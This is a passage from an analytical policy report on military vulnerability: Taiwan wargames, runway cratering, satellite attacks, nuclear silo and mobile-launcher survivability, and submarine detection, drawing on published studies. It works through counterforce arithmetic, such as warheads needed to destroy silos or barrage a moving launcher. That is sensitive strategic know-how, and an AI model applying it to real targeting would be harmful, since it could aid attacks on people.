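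The rules also allowed American players to strike first at Chinese airfields. They did not attack them in the base-case runs, but they did in half of the pessimistic runs, destroying between 66 and 748 aircraft. Both sides could therefore lose aircraft by waiting.

The results also depend on how well ships can shoot down missiles. The rules gave each interceptor a 70% chance of success and allowed two per missile, which together stop 91% of missiles. With further layers of defence, only 5.6% of ordinary cruise missiles hit. Since 1967, 34 of the 124 missiles fired at alert, defending ships have hit, or 27%. An attacker needs about 90 missiles to score five hits at the 5.6% rate, and 18 at the 27% rate. Weaker defences would endanger American carriers but hurt China more, because it would have far more ships exposed.

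Ammunition limited the American players more than sensing did. In every base run, they fired their entire stock of about 450 long-range anti-ship missiles within a week. The game gave little evidence on how well satellites would survive, because nobody has tried attacks on sensors in a major war and Cancian and colleagues had to assume they would be moderately effective.

### Closing a runway

The Stimson Center's *Runway Trap* (2026) explains how an attacker can keep aircraft out of a battle by cratering runways instead of destroying the aircraft. A fighter needs a strip of at least 5,000 by 50 feet (about 1,520 by 15 metres). Taiwan's longest military runway, at Ching Chuan Kang, is 12,000 feet long. One line of craters across the middle leaves two usable 6,000-foot pieces, but two lines leave three 4,000-foot pieces, which are too short. Fighters could also use the base's two taxiways,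 which take three more lines in total to close. Five successful cuts therefore ground every fighter there.

In Stimson's simulation, China attacks a runway each time crews fill the craters and reopen it, until its missiles run out. The closure therefore lasts roughly the number of attacks multiplied by the repair time, which is why faster repair helps much more than extra interceptors. The figures below are the shortest closures for Taiwan's fighters if they spread out over every usable airfield.

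| What Taiwan adds to dispersal | Shortest closure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 days |
| Many more interceptors | 8 days |
| Repair in 8 hours at military bases and 24 at civilian ones | 3 days |
| Both | 56 hours |

Interceptors do poorly because they are expensive and China has many missiles. Firing two American PAC-3 interceptors at one incoming missile costs about $7.4 million, while the missile costs $1 to 2 million and a long-range artillery rocket costs even less.

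The estimates leave out China's more advanced missiles and its bombers. Including them would lengthen the closures. But the estimates also assume that China always knows when a runway has reopened. If repairs took 24 hours and China, unable to see them, attacked every eight hours to be safe, it would use up its missiles three times as fast, and the closure would last less than four days instead of 11. If it waited longer between attacks, some fighters would take off. Closing runways for weeks therefore requires persistent sensing of the airfields, by satellites or by drones that survive over Taiwan.

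The Stimson Center's *Cratering Effects* (2024) estimated that China could keep fighters from flying out of American bases in Japan for about 12 days, and out of Guam and other Pacific islands for about two. It found that runways in Japan could stay closed to large tanker aircraft for over a month, because tankers need more room than fighters. Without tankers, most American fighters cannot reach the Taiwan Strait and return. Bombers might have to fly from Australia, Hawaii or Alaska, which would mean fewer missions a day.

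The threat has grown quickly. RAND estimated that China could have closed Kadena, the main American air base on Okinawa, to fighters for four to ten days in 2010 and for 16 to 43 days in 2017. For the longer figure, RAND assumed that China would concentrate on Kadena and neglect other targets.

Stimson's findings are hard to reconcile with the more optimistic war game results. In the base runs, the battle at sea was largely over within ten days. If fighters based in Japan cannot fly for 12 days, bombers, submarines and Taiwan's shore missiles would have to fight that battle without them, and Cancian and colleagues call American use of the Japanese bases a condition of success. However, any missiles China fires at runways in Japan are not available against ships or Taiwan's army, and an attack on Japan gives the Japanese government a strong reason to fight. In one of the three base runs, the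 Chinese players decided not to attack Japan.

Stimson's main worry is that if Chinese leaders expect to keep American aircraft away for a month, they may think they can take Taiwan before help arrives, even if an invasion would fail.

### What Iran did to American bases

The 2026 war tested several of these ideas. *'Slow-Motion Defeat'* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Iranian missiles and drones damaged 15 American bases in the Gulf and left the US Navy struggling to support its ships from Bahrain. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) describes hits on radars, satellite communications and important aircraft at bases in five countries. *The end of the American way of war?* (Brookings, 2026) concludes that American forces stationed in the Middle East no longer have a sanctuary from attack.

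Kelly argues that China could do far more damage to Okinawa, Guam and American bases in South Korea than Iran did to the 15 bases it hit. China has many more missiles, and the United States would find them harder to suppress, so Iran's results are a low estimate of the danger. But American aircraft kept flying from the Middle East throughout the war, so the damage did not close all 15 bases. The war is better evidence that missiles can reach airfields than that they can shut them down for weeks.

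Iran also did this after its enemies had struck first, and an American first strike on China's mobile missiles would be even less likely to save the bases. A Chinese first strike would have better prospects, because its targets would be runways and parked aircraft rather than hidden launchers. In the Western Pacific, firing first therefore mainly benefits the side whose opponent depends on a few fixed bases.

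### Blinding the other side

Each side has reason to attack the other's satellites early, because both need satellites to hit ships at long range. Satellites are also easy to destroy, since their orbits are predictable and an object placed in their path will hit them fast enough to destroy them without an explosive. Biddle and Oelrich estimated that a weapon for this costs a hundredth to a thousandth as much as the large satellites it would destroy. They did not expect debris to deter its use, because the attacker would probably lose no more than one extra satellite a decade for each one it destroyed.

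Timing adds to the incentive to attack satellites first, because a targeting satellite is most useful at the start of a war, when its owner has a full stock of missiles and the enemy's ships are still close. If China blinded American satellites on the first day, it could fire at carriers while the United States struggled to aim its own missiles. An American commander who expected this would want to destroy the Chinese satellites first. Cancian and colleagues assumed that American leaders would not be the first to shoot satellites down but would reply in kind, and that both sides would immediately jam each other and dazzle satellites with bright light.

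Links on the ground are targets for the same reason. By attacking radars and satellite communications, Iran damaged the means of directing aircraft and missiles without having to find the aircraft or missiles. Jamming a link is reversible and kills nobody, so a government may try it before deciding on war, but its opponent may see it as the start of an attack. Some of the same satellites help warn of nuclear attack, so blinding them is more dangerous.

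Large satellite constellations weaken the case for striking first. Biddle and Oelrich wrote before companies put thousands of small satellites into orbit. They acknowledged that the attacker's cost advantage shrinks as satellites get smaller, but thought it would not disappear. An attacker can reach a low satellite from the ground only when it passes nearby, so shooting down hundreds would take time and alert the victim, though jamming may still work against all of them at once.

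Losing satellites would matter least in the Taiwan Strait. A drone flying five kilometres above Taiwan can see ships about 250 kilometres away, so the defenders could still find an invasion fleet. China's aircraft could also watch the sea around Taiwan from over the mainland. If both sides lost their satellites, China would find it much harder to hit carriers far out in the Pacific, and the United States would find it harder to help Taiwan from there. On balance, this would favour forces fighting close to home, which here include both China's and Taiwan's.

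### Reducing the reward for firing first

Shelters and dispersal increase the number of missiles needed for a surprise attack on aircraft. Suppose 48 fighters stand in the open and each missile scatters bomblets over an area holding eight of them. Six missiles can destroy them all. If each fighter has its own concrete shelter, the attacker needs one accurate missile per shelter, or 48. If there are 96 shelters and the attacker can't tell which are occupied, it needs 96 missiles, and each destroys half a fighter on average instead of eight. In the war game, Cancian and colleagues put the price of 400 new shelters at $2.4 billion, or $6 million each, far less than a modern fighter costs.

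Spreading aircraft over civilian airports has a similar effect if they are too far apart for one missile to hit two. It requires more mechanics, fuel and guards, and in a crisis it may look like preparation for an attack. Shelters avoid that problem because governments build them years earlier. Dispersed aircraft are also less safe than their distance from the enemy suggests. In *Concrete Sky*, Walton and Shugart warn that Chinese forces, including special forces, could attack American airfields anywhere, even in the continental United States. Ukraine carried out a similar attack on Russian bombers in Siberia.

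In *Iran's mountain shelters offer Taiwan a China survival playbook*, Honrada (2026) takes the quick recovery of Iran's Eagle 44 air base after strikes as proof that hardened mountain shelters still work. Taiwan already has underground shelters at its major bases. Its fighters might survive inside them but be unable to take off from damaged runways, so the bases also need repair crews who can work under attack and enough quick-setting concrete to keep repairing them.

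Stimson's analysts recommend that Taiwan depend less on runways. They argue that Taiwan only has to deny China the control of the air that an invasion would require, and can do so with drones and mobile anti-aircraft missiles. These weapons would give China fewer targets worth hitting in a first strike, while leaving its fleet exposed on every crossing. In a blockade they would have the same weakness as fighters, because they could keep Chinese aircraft away from Taiwan but could not bring cargo ships into port.

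## Land-based nuclear missiles

A state can protect a nuclear missile on land by putting it in a silo, which is a reinforced concrete shaft in the ground, or by moving it around on a launcher. Satellites photograph silos during construction, so the enemy knows where they are. The missiles inside depend entirely on the concrete, which protects them less as warheads become more accurate. A mobile launcher has almost no such protection. The Russian SS-25 weighs more than 100 tons and travels on public roads, and a nuclear explosion several kilometres away can wreck it. It survives only if the enemy does not know where it is, so better sensors threaten it.

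### How accuracy wore down the silo

Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by the distance from the target within which half its warheads land. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, puts this distance at 183 metres for the best American ballistic missile of the mid-1980s and 90 to 120 metres by 2010. It is now effectively about 60 metres, because a new fuse measures the warhead's height near the end of its flight. The fuse sets the warhead off early if it is about to overshoot and lets it fly on if it is falling short.

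If a warhead can destroy a silo from anywhere within a distance R, and its median miss distance is M, the chance that it lands close enough is 1 − ½^((R/M)²). Press uses the case of a 335-kiloton warhead against a silo that withstands a blast of 3,000 pounds per square inch, for which R is roughly 233 metres. The table also assumes that one missile in five fails before it reaches its target.

| Median miss | Lands close enough | Destroys the silo, allowing for failures | Survivors from 200 silos, two warheads each |
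|---|---|---|---|
| 183 metres | 68% | 54% | 42 |
| 120 metres | 93% | 74% | 13 |
| 60 metres | almost 100% | 80% | 8 |

The top row gives the 1985 figures from *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability* (2018), by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. The paper puts the present chance at about 75% for a warhead on a land-based missile and, for the best submarine warhead, at about 80%, up from less than 10% in 1985. Their 2017 brief for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, gives about 90% for the submarine warhead, so these numbers are accurate to perhaps ten percentage points.

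Further gains in accuracy would add little. Halving the miss distance from 120 to 60 metres destroys only five more silos, because almost every remaining failure is a missile that broke down. Lieber and Press nevertheless conclude that a strike today could destroy all 200 silos. The attacker can make up for breakdowns in two ways. One is to fire more warheads at each silo. Planners used to stop at two because of "fratricide", in which one warhead's explosion ruins the next. Warheads had to arrive at least three to five seconds apart, but six to eight seconds after a near miss, a cloud of dust shielded the silo. Dust is now less of a problem because accurate warheads rarely miss, and a missile that breaks down on the way raises no dust over the target. With three warheads per silo, the average number of surviving silos falls to 1.6, and with four, which takes 800 warheads, it falls to 0.3.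 The other way, which uses fewer warheads, is to notice which missiles have failed and assign their targets to missiles held in reserve. American crews can do this within minutes.

More accurate missiles could also destroy silos while killing fewer civilians. The distance at which a warhead destroys a silo grows with the cube root of its explosive power, so a missile that misses by half as much needs only an eighth of the power. Its warhead can also explode high enough to cause little fallout. Press thinks this may make leaders less reluctant to launch such a strike.

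In a letter, the physicists Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald (2018) accepted Lieber and Press's calculation but doubted that it mattered. At the time, only the United States and Russia kept a large share of their weapons in silos, and governments had known for decades that silos were vulnerable. Since then, China has started building about 350 silos. Silos can still be useful because an attacker must use many warheads to destroy them, and an owner with good warning might launch its missiles before those warheads land. But a state that plans to absorb the attack and then retaliate has to rely on other forces.

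### Watching the roads of North Korea

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that sensors are now making mobile launchers vulnerable, as accuracy did with silos. Its best-known evidence is a computer model of how much of North Korea's road network the United States could watch with its existing radar satellites, drones flying outside North Korean airspace, and stealthy drones that could probably fly inside it. The satellites could image the roads around the missile bases at least every 90 minutes, and the drones could watch the whole network continuously. The model left out ordinary cameras on satellites, sensors hidden on the ground and anything that allies might contribute.

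They conclude that states can no longer take survival through concealment for granted. Rich states can keep their forces safe with effort, while poorer ones facing the United States will struggle. They also think the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal, since a smaller arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets and a treaty on nuclear weapons does not limit the conventional weapons and sensors that might be used against them. Schelling's 1960 arithmetic on missile numbers also supported the case against cuts.

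The model shows that sensors could observe the roads, but not that they would find the launchers. North Korea can keep launchers in tunnels, where a camera watching the road cannot see them. Carr and MacDonald mainly objected that Lieber and Press listed improvements for the side that searches and almost none for the side that hides, which can jam the links between sensors, attack satellites and build decoys. Lieber and Press replied that a launcher crew's job has still become much harder. A few decades ago nobody could watch a large area deep inside another country. Now the crew has to time its moves between satellite passes and worry about sensors buried beside the road.

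North Korea is also about the easiest case because it is small and has weak air defences. Jan Ludvik points out in *Article Review 88* (2017) that Lieber and Press admit in a footnote that their result does not carry over directly to Russia or China. China has about 80 times North Korea's area, and it could shoot at drones that North Korea might never detect.

To track missile launchers in a large country, an attacker would depend mostly on satellites. The doctoral thesis *Hide and Seek* (MacDonald, 2021) simulated constellations of radar satellites trying to follow launchers. Tracking them took at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and countermeasures that were cheap or already available defeated the system.

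Cost may be the weaker half of MacDonald's argument. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes how fast prices have fallen. The American company Planet runs 21 SkySat camera satellites, which cost less than $5 million each. Together they can photograph a given place six times a day on average, and Planet wants to raise that to 30 times a day. Launching a kilogram into low orbit cost about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle and costs about $1,500 on a Falcon Heavy rocket. SkySats need daylight and clear skies, so they can't replace radar satellites, but if radar satellites become cheap in the same way, the cost MacDonald cites will fall. His countermeasures would work just as well as before, and Fetter and Sankaran add that the new technologies give the hider new ways to deceive.

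Press objects to this way of testing the question. He says critics take one sensor at a time, find its limits and declare launchers safe, whereas a real hunt combines many sensors with years of watching how crews behave. That is a fair criticism of the thesis, which covers only radar satellites. MacDonald does consider several kinds of sensor used together in his later *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), where he argues that most writers assume, without saying so, that crews will operate their launchers badly.

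### While the missile is in the air

Even if an attacker fires as soon as a sensor finds a mobile launcher, the launcher can drive on while the missile is in flight, and the missile can't follow it. A ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes between Russia and the United States and about 10 from the North Atlantic to Moscow, according to Frank von Hippel's *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"* (2017). Press explains that American nuclear weapons generally take no guidance signals from outside, because an enemy might jam the signals or use them to break into the weapon.

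The area in which the launcher might be is π(vt)² for a speed v and a delay t, so it grows with the square of the delay. The attacker has to destroy all of it. The table assumes that the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and that each warhead wrecks any launcher within three kilometres, which is about right for a 100-kiloton explosion in the air and an unarmoured vehicle. One warhead then covers 28 square kilometres, or six kilometres of road.

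| Time from last sighting to impact | Distance driven | Area to destroy | Warheads if it can go anywhere | Warheads if it stays on one road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² | 5 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² | 45 | 7 |
| 2 hours | 80 km | 20,100 km² | 712 | 27 |

The figures in the fourth column should be about a fifth higher, because circles have to overlap to leave no gaps. The last row is for a launcher that left just after a radar satellite passed, with 90 minutes until the next pass plus a 30-minute flight.

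A 100-ton vehicle falls between the last two columns. It cannot drive across a rice field or through a forest, but each road junction adds another stretch that the attacker has to hit. The launcher's chance of survival therefore depends heavily on the terrain and the road network. On a mountain road with no junctions, it is vulnerable even if the missile takes half an hour to arrive.

Most launchers, however, would not be driving when an attack began, so driving on protects a force far better if it has good warning. Take a force of 100 launchers that each move to a new hiding place every six hours, at times the enemy can't predict, and spend half an hour on the road. About 17 will be on the road at some point during a 30-minute missile flight, and about 11 during a 10-minute one. In the 30-minute case, an attacker who knows where every launcher is when he fires can hit the other 83 with one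 warhead each. If he uses seven on each of the 17, he needs 202 in total, which a large nuclear power could spare. If an alarm sends all 100 onto the roads as he fires, he needs 700, or thousands if they can reach a dense road network.

All of this assumes that the attacker starts with perfect knowledge, since he needs a last known position to aim a barrage around.

### What faster analysis adds

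Several writers expect AI to reveal where an enemy's nuclear forces are. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) argues that constant sensing and analysis of very large data sets let a state reliably detect an enemy's retaliatory forces, perhaps including mobile missiles. *AI and ISR*, an essay on an online forum, says pattern recognition is making it possible to track such forces "in something close to real time". In the introduction to a set of essays on new technology and nuclear stability, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) warn that non-nuclear weapons and tools may become able to cripple a retaliatory strike, which would give states a reason to attack first. Press makes the most specific claim, that AI is already helping to pick hidden and moving targets out of raw data and will improve as it trains on more recordings of launchers.

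The moving-launcher calculation gives some idea of the effect of faster image analysis alone. Suppose satellites pass over every 48 minutes, which is Planet's goal of 30 visits a day, evenly spread. The latest picture is then 24 minutes old on average. If human analysts need an hour to find the launcher in it and the missile flies for 30 minutes, the launcher has had 114 minutes to drive. Software that finds the launcher in one minute cuts this to 55. If the launcher can go anywhere, the area it could be in shrinks by a factor of more than four, and the number of warheads needed to cover that area falls from about 640 to about 150.

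That is a large saving, but the attacker would still need an impractical number of warheads for one launcher. Even faster software would save at most one of the 55 minutes. The rest of the delay comes from the gap between satellite passes and the missile's flight, so the attacker would need continuous surveillance and missiles fired from close by. With both, the top row of the table would apply again. AI therefore helps most when the attacker already has drones overhead, as over North Korea, and less when it depends on satellites, as over China.

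False alarms are the other difficulty, even with very good software. If a region has 100 launchers and 100,000 heavy lorries, software that recognises 99% of the launchers and mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher will flag 99 launchers and 100 lorries, so about half its alarms will be wrong. As with decoys, the attacker can strike everything or check with a second kind of sensor, and the hider can respond by making launchers look more like lorries. Press acknowledges the debate over whether AI helps deception as much as detection, but argues that even if it does, the owners of launchers will feel less sure of them than they used to.

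### What American intelligence could do

People who doubt that mobile launchers can be found and destroyed usually point to the Scud hunt of 1991. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, think this is the wrong precedent. The coalition had hardly studied the Scud force beforehand, whereas the United States watched Soviet missile units for years. Iraqi crews took their orders by landline and courier, which left no radio traffic to intercept but would be impractical for a nuclear force. A Scud also weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, a Soviet mobile missile. Pilots in 1991 took few risks to destroy a conventional weapon, and they had to hit the launcher, while a nuclear warhead only has to land near it.

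Long and Green describe the American response to Soviet mobile missiles. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a presidential directive ordered an urgent programme against mobile missiles. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the programme had to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75% of the force.

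The Americans tracked the SS-25 mainly through its radio traffic. Each launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a support lorry with a field kitchen, and guards, and the crews had to talk to one another and to headquarters. Satellites could locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres, which was not much use on its own. Decoded messages were more useful. If a crew regularly reported being at a code-named location, and years of satellite pictures showed which clearing it used each time, the Americans would eventually learn where that location was. After that, a single decoded report would give away the launcher's position.

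The Air Force also worked on firing at such positions quickly. A 1988 analysis found that new procedures could retarget ten Minuteman missiles in just under 12 minutes. That delay, added to a 30-minute flight, nearly doubles the area in which the launcher might be. A very expensive stealth drone was meant to keep launchers in view, but the government cancelled it after the Cold War ended. Its successor, the RQ-170, has flown undetected over Pakistan and Iran, though one came down in Iran in 2011.

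How well all this worked is secret. Censors blacked out both pages on mobile missiles in the NSA history. Long and Green rely on indirect evidence, including a Russian officer's reference to Western press reports that the Americans had located the SS-24, a missile carried on trains. But they show that outsiders have been too sceptical of American intelligence before. In the 1950s most RAND analysts thought the United States could not even find Soviet air bases, while it was mapping them from interviews with some 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union.

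Their evidence does not show that mobile missiles are vulnerable in general, and they take no position on whether a first strike would have worked at any particular time. The official goal was to destroy half to three-quarters of the launchers, which would leave 25 to 50 of a force of 100.

### China's missiles in 2035

China is building silos and mobile launchers at the same time. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled a nuclear first strike on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured" in each case. CSIS has since run a version of his model for China's force in 2025 and for a notional force in 2035.

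In a modelled American strike on China's silos, none survives in 2025. In 2035, with 350 new silos, two or three missiles survive. The result assumes that American submarine warheads are as accurate as earlier studies say, that half of China's silo missiles carry nuclear warheads in peacetime, and that China doesn't launch before the warheads arrive. CSIS thinks China would need a much better warning system to launch in time, since it has only three early-warning satellites.

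More of China's mobile launchers survive a strike if China has time to send them out. In peacetime they sit in known garrisons, and very few survive. In the model, launchers on high alert drive to underground sites prepared in advance. Even then, CSIS expects a strike in the 2030s to leave at most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads of 425 kilotons each.

That figure depends above all on how likely American sensors are to spot a launcher, and CSIS takes those probabilities from Wu's paper. Because a launcher can be spotted at several points on its journey, small changes in the probabilities matter. If 100 launchers each pass three such points, 34 get through unseen when the chance of detection at each point is 30%, but only about 13 do when it is 50%. A few government offices may know which probability is closer to the truth, but nobody else does, so the 22 is best read as one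 point in a wide range.

CSIS still calls a strike of this kind very difficult, mainly because the United States would have to keep about half its deployed warheads in reserve to deter Russia. If it has around 1,550, the limit under the expired New START treaty, that leaves 775. An attacker can't be sure which silos hold armed missiles, so it would have to target all 350, and two warheads for each would use 700. The remaining 75 would have to cover the garrisons, the underground sites and any launchers on the road. Conventional cruise missiles could hit some of the targets, but a war over Taiwan might already have used them up, and they lack the range to reach silo fields deep inside China. The United States also couldn't count on its drones being able to circle over the launchers, as Israeli drones did over Iran.

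Thirty warheads would devastate American cities. But CSIS notes that supporters of better missile defences hope to intercept a strike of that size, so a Chinese planner could not count on 30 surviving warheads getting through. Press recommends mixing hardened silos with mobile launchers, as China seems to be doing. An attacker then has to solve two different problems, and if hunting the launchers takes time, the silo crews get warning.

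For most of its nuclear history China did without such insurance. Wu concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence was very low, and that the mere possibility of retaliation seemed enough. Ludvik's reading of past crises offers some support. Stronger powers several times considered destroying a small rival's nuclear weapons, but they did not do it in any of those crises. He attributes this to conventional deterrence, allies, norms and geography as well as to the weapons themselves. Press thinks China has since changed its mind and now wants a force that would certainly survive.

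## Ballistic missile submarines and the transparent ocean debate

A state that doubts its silos and launchers would survive an attack can also put missiles to sea. A ballistic missile submarine, or SSBN, runs on nuclear power, carries nuclear missiles and can stay submerged for months. Because it lacks a silo's concrete protection, its safety on patrol depends on the enemy not knowing where it is. Some analysts expect sensors and software to make the oceans "transparent" by the 2050s, or even the 2030s. Others think SSBNs will stay hidden for decades. Much of the disagreement is about how far away a sensor can detect a quiet submarine, which determines how many sensors are needed to cover an ocean.

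### How sound gives a submarine away

Sea water absorbs radar waves and light within a few centimetres to about 100 metres, but sound can travel through it for tens or hundreds of kilometres, and sometimes thousands. *Climate Change and Military Power*, a study of submarine detection in warming seas, notes that the organisation that listens for secret nuclear tests has 170 seismic stations on land but only 11 underwater stations, partly because sound carries so far in the sea.

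Passive sonar only listens, mainly for the low hum of a submarine's machinery and propeller. Active sonar sends out a pulse, or "ping", and listens for the echo. It works even against a silent submarine, but the submarine hears the ping before the echo gets back to the searcher. A searcher who wants to stay hidden therefore has to rely on passive sonar.

Engineers predict whether a passive sonar will detect a submarine with the sonar equation:

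SL − TL − NL + AG + PG ≥ DT

All the terms are in decibels, where every 10 decibels is a tenfold change in intensity. SL is the sound the submarine gives off, TL is the loss on the way to the sonar, and NL is the background noise. AG is the gain from using many microphones to listen in one direction, and PG is the gain from processing the signal. DT is the margin the operators require before they call a detection. With a lower margin, they miss fewer submarines but get more false alarms.

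Suppose a submarine's source level is 120 decibels, the background noise is 70, the array gain is 20, the processing gain is zero and the detection threshold is 10. The sound can then lose 60 decibels before it becomes undetectable, which happens at one kilometre if it spreads evenly in all directions. A submarine 20 decibels quieter would escape detection beyond 100 metres. Software that added 6 decibels of processing gain would double the original range to two kilometres, while a busy shipping lane that added 10 decibels of noise would cut it to about 320 metres. These numbers are invented, but modern submarines are hard to hear even at close range. In 2009 a British and a French ballistic missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

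Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second. Its speed varies by a few per cent with temperature, salinity and pressure, and it bends towards water in which it travels more slowly. In the deep ocean, sound that starts in the layer where it travels slowest, known as the sound channel, bends back whenever it moves above or below that layer, so it can cross very long distances. Near the surface, warm water can bend a ship's sonar downwards and leave a "shadow zone" in which a submarine can hide.

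Local conditions can therefore matter as much as the equipment. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), a survey by an analyst who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, collects the relevant measurements. Off the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change of direction can alter sound loss by 20 to 30 decibels. Background noise in the deep South China Sea varies by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, where Russian SSBNs patrol, growing ship traffic has recently raised the noise by about 10 decibels a decade.

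### Signals other than sound

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and an aircraft can detect this from roughly 1 to 1.5 kilometres away. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so at six kilometres, the range some people claim for new quantum sensors, it is 216 times weaker than at one. A sensor sensitive enough to detect it at that range will also pick up far more natural variation in the magnetic field. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, concludes that quantum sensors may improve detection but are unlikely to upset nuclear deterrence, because it is hard to tell a submarine from this noise.

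A moving submarine also stirs the water behind it, and the disturbance can reach the surface, where a radar satellite might detect it. American and Soviet scientists worked on this from the 1970s. Published calculations suggest that the chance of detection drops sharply when the submarine is slow or deep, or when the wind is strong. SSBNs on patrol can stay slow and deep, so the method threatens them less than it threatens attack submarines moving fast through shallow water.

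### How many sensors an ocean needs

A sensor that detects submarines within a distance r covers an area of πr². Stefanick estimates that Chinese SSBNs probably patrol in about 3 million square kilometres of water, and gives a similar figure for Russia's. American SSBNs can patrol in tens of millions. The table uses 30 million for the American SSBNs and gives the minimum number of fixed sensors needed, without counting the overlap between circles, which adds about a fifth.

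| Detection distance | Sensors for 3 million km² | Sensors for 30 million km² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 96 | 955 |
| 10 km | 9,550 | 95,500 |
| 1 km | 955,000 | 9,550,000 |

If a submarine becomes so quiet that sensors can hear it from only a tenth of the distance, the searcher needs a hundred times as many sensors to cover the same area. A navy that can no longer hear submarines from far away therefore can't easily compensate by adding sensors.

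Guarding a strait takes far fewer sensors, because they only have to form a line. The Miyako Strait, one of the main exits from the East China Sea to the Pacific, is about 250 kilometres wide. Chinese naval researchers estimated that an American seabed array there could detect a slow Chinese submarine from 5 to 63 kilometres away, depending on the noise and the method of listening. Covering the strait would take two arrays at the longest range and 25 at the shortest. For a fast submarine, they estimated a range of 50 to 90 kilometres.

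Attack submarines can replace some of the sensors, but the search takes longer. An attack submarine that hears an SSBN from 10 kilometres and searches at 10 kilometres an hour covers 4,800 square kilometres a day. Stefanick imagines ten of them searching a 3-million-square-kilometre patrol area for five SSBNs, with each SSBN in its own known fifth of the area. If the SSBNs stayed still, the search would take 63 days. If they move, they can enter water that has already been searched, so the hunters need about 180 days for a 95% chance of finding any particular one. These assumptions favour the hunters, because nobody interferes with them and their sonar gives no false alarms.

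The same ten hunters would need 625 days to sweep an ocean of 30 million square kilometres once, or 17 years if they could hear the SSBNs from only one kilometre away.

### What the US Navy achieved in the Cold War

The US Navy once found Soviet submarines on a large scale. In the 1950s it began placing hydrophones, or underwater microphones, at strategic points on the ocean floor. Soviet submarines were loud, and their low-frequency noise travelled a long way. American listeners eventually learned to identify individual Soviet submarines by hull number.

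American attack submarines also trailed Soviet SSBNs, in some cases from port. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so the hunter has to estimate the distance by manoeuvring and watching how the direction changes. This requires moving faster than the target without being heard, which the Americans could do because their submarines were much quieter. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, later told interviewers that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

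His account is the best evidence that a navy has ever come close to exposing another's SSBNs all at once. It is one commander's memory of his own side's success, which was never tested in war. That success also took many submarines. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, compared with about 50 in 2022, and it publicly declared in its 1986 Maritime Strategy that they would go after Soviet SSBNs in a war.

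In response, the Soviet navy increasingly operated its SSBNs in "bastions", defended seas close to home where ships and aircraft could drive away forces hunting them. Soviet engineers also made submarines quieter, and the Akula attack submarines of the late Cold War were about as hard to detect as the American Los Angeles class. In 1992 a Russian attack submarine hit the USS Baton Rouge, a Los Angeles-class submarine, off Murmansk. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its old acoustic advantage over Russia or establish a similar one over China.

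### The case for transparency

People who expect the oceans to become transparent generally accept that submarines have become quieter, but argue that many cheap sensors of different kinds, linked by software, will detect submarines that a few good microphones no longer can. Mendenhall (2018), in *Fluid Foundations*, argues that ocean transparency is a matter of degree and changes over time, and notes that civilian needs such as climate research increasingly drive the development of ocean sensors. Baker (2024), in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, expects swarms of underwater drones to find and follow SSBNs. A submarine's crew would struggle to hear small, slow drones and would not dare to use active sonar against them. Baker concedes that the drones need better batteries and sonar, and that sending data from deep water in real time is still a long way off,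 but tells the US military to treat their success as a matter of "when".

*Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020), from the Australian National University, is the best-known attempt to estimate the probability that the oceans will become transparent. The team held a two-day workshop in 2019 and listed developments that could affect submarine detection by the 2050s, including better sensors, batteries, drones and underwater communication. They gave each development a starting probability of 50%, then judged how strongly progress on one would affect another. For example, they thought it 75% likely that good enough underwater communication would allow good enough drones. They also read 16 papers and reports, scored each for reliability, and turned its content into an opinion on one or more of the developments. Intelfuze, a program designed for intelligence analysts,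 combined all this into an overall estimate.

| Assumption | Probability that the oceans become transparent |
|---|---|
| All factors included | 80% |
| No help from favourable geography | 71% |
| No progress in hiding submarines | 88% |
| Neither | 83% |

*Transparent Oceans?* concludes that better ways of hiding submarines would make little difference, and that the task of avoiding detection may be "insuperable". It sensibly prefers words such as "likely" to its numerical estimates, which it says could give a false sense of precision.

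The result depends heavily on the opinions they fed in. Their list includes 26 opinions from the literature on whether sensing, computing and related fields would advance far enough. They rated 23 of these at 90%, and none below 65%. Two think-tank reports supplied 13 of all 29 opinions. They also counted a study that used DNA in sea water to find sharks as 90% support for sensors that will detect the next generation of stealthy submarines. That study provides little evidence about whether a submarine could be followed across the Pacific.

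The program also does not require every development to arrive together. If a working network needed five of them, each with an independent 90% chance, the overall chance would be 59%, as with the five steps of the kill chain. But their chances may well be linked, because progress in computing or materials would help several of them at once, and that would raise the figure.

The study counts an ocean as transparent if sensors can detect large unusual objects in it, which is much easier than tracking every SSBN for weeks. Most SSBNs could therefore survive an attack even if the study's 80% figure is right.

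### China's sensors and the 5% claim

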